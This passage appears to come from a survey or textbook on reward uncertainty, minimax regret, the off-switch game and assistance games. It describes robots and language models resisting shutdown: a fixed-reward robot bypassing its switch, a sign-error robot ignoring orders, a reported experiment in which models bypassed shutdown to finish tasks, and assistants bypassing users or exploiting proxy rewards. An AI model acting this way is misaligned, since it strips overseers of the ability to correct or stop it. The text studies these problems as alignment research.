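A third task modelled a system that prompts people with dementia through an activity such as washing their hands. Its reward had 12 parameters, including the benefit of finishing and the penalty for an intrusive prompt. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier kept a small set of nondominated policies. After each answer to a question about the reward, they dropped policies that were no longer optimal for any reward still possible and added new ones. About 12 questions reduced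 the limit on maximum regret to a fifth of its starting level, and about 60 were enough to find the optimal policy. With a fixed set of policies, the limit stopped falling at 18% of its starting level.

In the 2009 experiments, the answers came from the true reward and contained no mistakes. Real people may also judge a state by what it leads to, confusing reward with value, the mistake that kept the roofing firm at its estimates. Regan and Boutilier mention this problem but do not address it.

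### What an answer is worth

If the robot could learn whether the soil is sown before choosing, it would follow A on bare soil and C on sown soil, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Without that information it expects 8.8 from A, so the value of the information is 0.4. This equals A's expected regret, 0.1 × 4. A robot that maximises expected value should ask only if asking lowers its reward by less than 0.4. A designer concerned with maximum regret might accept a much larger loss, because knowing the answer reduces maximum regret from 3 to 0.

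The value of the information depends on the chance of seed and is highest, at 2, when that chance is one half. The lowest maximum regret that a mixture of policies can achieve is also 2. By the minimax theorem of game theory, these two numbers are always equal for a finite set of rewards, so minimax regret is an upper limit on the value of full information under any probabilities.

An agent that can observe its true reward may not need to ask a person what it is. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that cannot observe its rewards can guarantee an expected return of only 5, by choosing evenly at random. An agent that can observe them tries one action at random and then keeps to the better one, for an expected return of 9.5. A robot with a misspecified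 reward observes only the proxy, so it usually has to ask.

Judging questions one at a time can undervalue them. Boutilier therefore treats elicitation as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent cannot see the state and keeps a probability distribution over it instead. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The agent can ask a question, which has a cost and may get a wrong answer, or make a final decision, which ends the process. The value of a distribution P is the larger of two quantities: the expected utility of the best decision now, and the maximum over questions of

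−cost + γ Σ Pr(answer) V(P after that answer).

In Boutilier's example, six outcomes form a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, each worth about 0.95, and values the others at about 0.05. All six pairs are equally likely. Six risky decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and a safe decision is worth about 0.75. At first, each risky decision is worth only 0.35. If the user confirms liking one outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision is worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, still less than 0.75. No single answer changes the choice, so a system that plans only one question ahead asks none. But three well-chosen questions always identify the pair if the answers are reliable. Asking them subtracts 0.06 in total and raises the value of the best decision from 0.75 to 0.95.

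Boutilier's program did ask questions in this case, but it could solve the problem only approximately, and it sometimes asked pointless questions or looped.

A designer who will learn the true reward only after deployment can instead prepare several policies and choose between them later. A robot with both A and C ready would have no regret in the original table. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) studies how to choose such a set, and *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that finding the best set is computationally hard when transitions are uncertain.

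### Training on the situations with the most regret

Recent experiments compare these rules as training objectives, although the uncertainty in those experiments is about which environment the agent will face. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was in the top left corner of most training mazes, so a mouse that just went to that corner did nearly as well as one that looked for the cheese.

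If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the best possible average return. Training that stops within 1% of the best average can therefore produce this behaviour. But the mouse's maximum regret is the full value of the cheese, so a training method that searches for mazes with high regret will keep finding the ones where the mouse fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the lowest possible maximum regret is within ε of the best expected return for any mix of mazes.

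In two of the three games, training on randomly drawn levels led to the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. Training on high-regret levels usually required fewer distinguishing levels. The strongest version of this method calculated the exact best return for each level, and it worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

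A trainer normally has to estimate the best return possible on a level, for instance by using the highest return the agent has achieved there. This estimate failed in a game about collecting keys to open chests. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates missed much of its regret. One regret-based method then did worse than training on random levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one attempt to estimate regret more accurately.

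Maximin has a different problem as a training objective. If the cheese is walled off in some mazes, every policy scores 0 there, just as every policy was worth −5 when the parcels were ruined. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the worst case can then still produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

The reward in these experiments was correct in every maze, including the rare ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a real reward function may be wrong in exactly those rare situations, so their results do not show that regret-based training can correct a bad reward.

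### When the true reward is not in the set

All three rules can fail badly if the true reward is outside the set. Suppose the route that avoids the soil disturbs nesting birds, which does 20 units of damage that nobody has listed. C is then worth −18 instead of the guaranteed 2. On bare soil its regret is 28, although the calculated maximum was 8. More questions about the soil would not reveal the birds, and after enough answers the calculated regret would be 0 and the robot would stop asking.

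Methods that estimate uncertainty from data have the same weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* gives less weight to rewards where several learned value estimates disagree, or where annotators do. It reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but it assumes that this disagreement bounds the reward error. If every estimate and every annotator leaves out the birds, there is no disagreement to detect. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest applying minimax regret to their sets of correlated proxies when the correlation is unknown. That would enlarge the set, but the true reward would still have to correlate with the proxy.

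A larger set of possible rewards is less likely to leave out the true one, but its guarantees are weaker. If each of the three routes might or might not disturb birds, independently of the others, minimax regret still picks B, but B's maximum regret rises from 3 to 23, even though the best and worst values in the original table differ by only 12.

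## A robot with an off switch: the value of deferring to a person

Nobody had told the robot about the nesting birds, but the householder might have stopped it if she had seen where it was going. A supervisor can prevent a harm that is missing from every list of possible rewards, as long as the robot lets her switch it off. A robot that maximises a fixed reward has a reason to resist, because it earns no more reward once it is off.

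Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this conflict in a game with one robot, one person and one proposed action. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch;
- shut itself down, which is worth 0;
- wait, which means announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

The action is worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot also tries to maximise U, but has only a probability distribution over U's possible values.

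Suppose a gardening robot is about to clear a patch of tall plants. With probability 0.6 they are weeds, and clearing them is worth 10 to the householder. With probability 0.4 she planted them herself, and clearing them is worth −12. Acting is worth 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision, she lets it clear weeds and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

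The same result holds in general. A rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. Acting yields U and shutting down yields 0, so waiting is at least as good as either on average. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The advantage over acting, 4.8 in the garden example, is the value of the information in the householder's decision.

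The proof depends on her decision being linked to U. If a faulty fuse cut the robot's power with a fixed probability q, waiting would be worth (1 − q) times the average of U, which is never more than the better of the other two options.

A robot that is certain of its reward learns nothing from the householder either. If its reward function gives 10 for clearing the patch, acting immediately and waiting for someone who never makes mistakes are both worth 10. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that she will stop it by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.9, so it bypasses the switch. It does so even if the reward function is wrong and she planted everything in the patch, because it treats any attempt to stop it as a mistake.

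Some language models have resisted being turned off. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of tasks and warned them that a shutdown would come before the end. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's message. Either a fixed goal or a learned habit of finishing tasks would explain the resistance.

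### When the person makes mistakes

If the householder makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 12 = 6 − 10.8e.

Acting is worth 1.2, so it is the better option once e exceeds about 0.44. This threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that the plants are weeds.

| Probability of weeds | Acting | Waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
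|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

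The value of waiting depends on which mistakes the person makes, as well as how often she makes them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula with separate error rates for good and bad actions. For the gardening robot, waiting is worth 6 times the chance that the householder allows a good action, minus 4.8 times the chance that she allows a bad one. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 1.2, the same as acting. If she saves some plants by stopping every bad action, but also stops 80% of the good ones, waiting is again worth 1.2. The robot is therefore indifferent between waiting and acting in both cases.

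People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the exponential rule, so that the chance of allowing the action rises smoothly with U. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² × (average slope of the person's response) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot).

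The slope is the rate at which the chance of approval rises with U. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If the person is perfectly rational and μ = 1, the robot gains about 0.40 by waiting when σ is 2, but only 0.004 when σ is 0.5.

Benavoli and colleagues remodelled the game so that the robot learns from the stated preferences of a person with limited rationality. They proved that the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the person's utility.

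In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it readier to wait for the person but worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available. The theorem assumes that asking does not itself reduce the reward. At 99% confidence, waiting gains at most 0.12, so even a slight delay could make the robot act without asking.

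### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a special case of what researchers now call an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as an MDP with two players, a person and a robot. At each step both see the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. Both aim to maximise the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

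where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does.

Finding the best pair of policies amounts to solving a partially observable MDP in which θ is part of the hidden state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only its probabilities for θ and the current state. This makes the problem exponentially easier than a general team problem in which every player has private observations, though it is still hard. The best pair also depends on the person and robot agreeing on their policies in advance, but a person can't be programmed to follow a policy.

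Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning separates inferring the reward from acting on it. If a robot adopted the inferred reward as its own, watching someone drink coffee every morning might lead it to try to get coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. A deeper problem is that the method assumes people behave as if no robot were watching, and behaving that way is often a poor way to teach.

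An example with paperclips and staples shows how much teaching can matter. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one. If θ is 0.49, she likes staples slightly more. If she considers only the value of her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are worth 0.02 less, and the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best pair of policies for the person and the robot, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

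In a simulated navigation task, a robot had lower regret when it learned from demonstrations designed to teach than when it learned from expert demonstrations. In the cooking task of *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes signals a preference by waiting, because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot.

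A robot that ignores such signals can remain uncertain no matter how rational the person is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for cases where everything a person would do for one goal also makes sense for another. Suppose someone who wants tea must start by boiling water, while someone who wants coffee can start by boiling water or grinding beans. If the two goals are equally likely and coffee drinkers choose their first step at random, seeing the person boil water raises the probability of tea to only two thirds. But a coffee drinker who knows the robot is watching would grind beans first, so boiling water would then be a clear sign of tea.

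### Russell's case for uncertain machines

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, argues that the whole field should adopt this approach. In what *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the standard model, people specify an objective and a machine pursues it. Russell calls this a mistake that came from applying a reasonable definition of human intelligence to machines. By that definition, people are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their own objectives. He argues that machines should instead pursue people's objectives, which "are in us, and not in the machines", so a machine is bound to be uncertain about them.

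In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives three principles for such machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Behaviour here includes requests, commands and inaction as well as deliberate demonstrations.

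Russell accepts that if the machine can never reduce its uncertainty, that uncertainty averages out, as it did for the robot near lava. The argument therefore depends on the machine continuing to receive information about preferences while it works. A fixed objective still suits problems such as chess, where people can state the goal completely. But in medical treatment, the preferences of the patient, family, doctors and insurers differ from case to case, and nobody knows them all at the start.

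Russell also lists problems that the theory has not solved. A machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. Most actions affect several people, whose preferences conflict and may be malicious. Preferences also change, so a machine might gradually change people so that they want things that are easier to provide. And nothing stops someone from deploying a machine of the older kind.

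### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house, but the person and the assistant can both place and break blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each correct change gives the pair a reward of 1, and each incorrect change gives them −1.

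A standard reinforcement learning method failed. An untrained assistant's changes are mostly wrong, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Even with adjustments to the method, the assistant built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself, and the paper warns that this could encourage an assistant to keep the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

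AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible actions. With the same simulated builder, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the builder's own block changes from 200 to 158.

The simulated builder had to resemble real people. Builders trained only to maximise reward worked much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. Those trained only to imitate recordings of five people predicted well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning worked best, and the final assistant trained with such a builder. On new houses, this builder made 245 changes alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert's help, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

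Real people then built the same house with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. People needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed other blocks that were wrong in the same way.

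These results show that an assistant can act usefully when it is very uncertain about its goal, but Laidlaw and colleagues did not test what happens when its assumptions are wrong. They gave it houses similar to its training houses and a reward that scored every block correctly. They also did not compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game.

They suggest extending the method to language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and a description of the user's task, or a set of tests for a program, would replace the house plan. Because the assistant would not see the description at first, it would have a reason to ask questions. But another language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so the judge's score would be a proxy reward that the assistant could exploit.

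### A robot that is uncertain about the wrong thing

An assistance game protects the person only if the rewards the robot considers possible include the right one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove this protection. A robot chooses between a safe project worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky project is worth either 2 or −50. The robot doesn't know θ, but the person does and can tell it what to do.

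With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky project is worth 2 or 54, which is more than 1 in either case. Although it is still uncertain about θ, nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so it ignores orders, including an order to shut down. The result is a loss of 50 in the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, which makes the average result negative whatever the person does.

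Carey then considers several repairs. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can order the safe project and shut down any robot that starts the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down would make even a correctly programmed robot shut down. The programmers could instead make shutting down exactly as rewarding as carrying on, but then any slight benefit from avoiding the button, such as a use for its parts, would make the robot avoid it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a more general result, Elliott Thornley's theorem that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will press it.

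One reply is to give the robot a wider range of possible rewards. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. When the robot's model left out features that the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still did better than the one that always obeyed. These results favor including too many features over too few, but doing so would not catch a sign error.

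Milli and colleagues also considered having the robot obey for a trial period while it checks whether its model predicts the person's orders. Carey's counterexample is a robot that cannot tell two actions apart. It predicts every order correctly because it records both actions as the same one. After the trial, it always performs the worse of the two. If the better action is shutting down, nobody can then turn the robot off by giving an order.

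Carey concludes that an off switch should be a small, separate module that programmers can verify, so that it does not depend on every other part of the system being right. The robot should also have no incentive to remove the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Under the off-switch theorem, the robot has a reason to wait only while it can learn something from the person's decision. Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot follows every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person is not, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

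If the robot's model is right, it is better for the robot to become less deferential. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but not let a child switch it to manual by accident. The robot also gains most in the long run from ignoring the orders of the least rational people, though it takes longer to learn what they want. But a robot with a wrong model can become just as confident, and the person then loses control of the robot when only she can see that it is wrong. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

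The robot may have another way to learn. Suppose the gardening robot could disable its switch and then look up the plants in the householder's records, which are always right. That would be worth 6, whereas waiting for a householder who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.46. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of such an alternative as a third condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated robot and a sufficiently rational person.

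### When the robot knows something the person does not

All these versions assume that the person knows at least as much about the action as the robot does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption and find that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person.

In one example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

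| Operating system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can base her decision only on her operating system's version. Running the code is worth −1 on average if she has version 1.0 and 2 if she has version 2.0, so she refuses in the first case and agrees in the second, for an overall average of 1. The assistant does better by running code for version 1.0 without asking and asking only about code for version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

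If one side knows everything the other does, that side can safely make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, it runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, it never needs to bypass her. But if its messages can convey only part of what it has seen, adding more possible messages can make it ask less often.

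Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. In their one-round games, the assistant bypasses the user only when that raises the payoff it shares with her. They argue that she may still have reason to object, because the payoff may leave out something she cares about. In that case, she may prefer an assistant that always asks, even though it scores 1 instead of 1.75.
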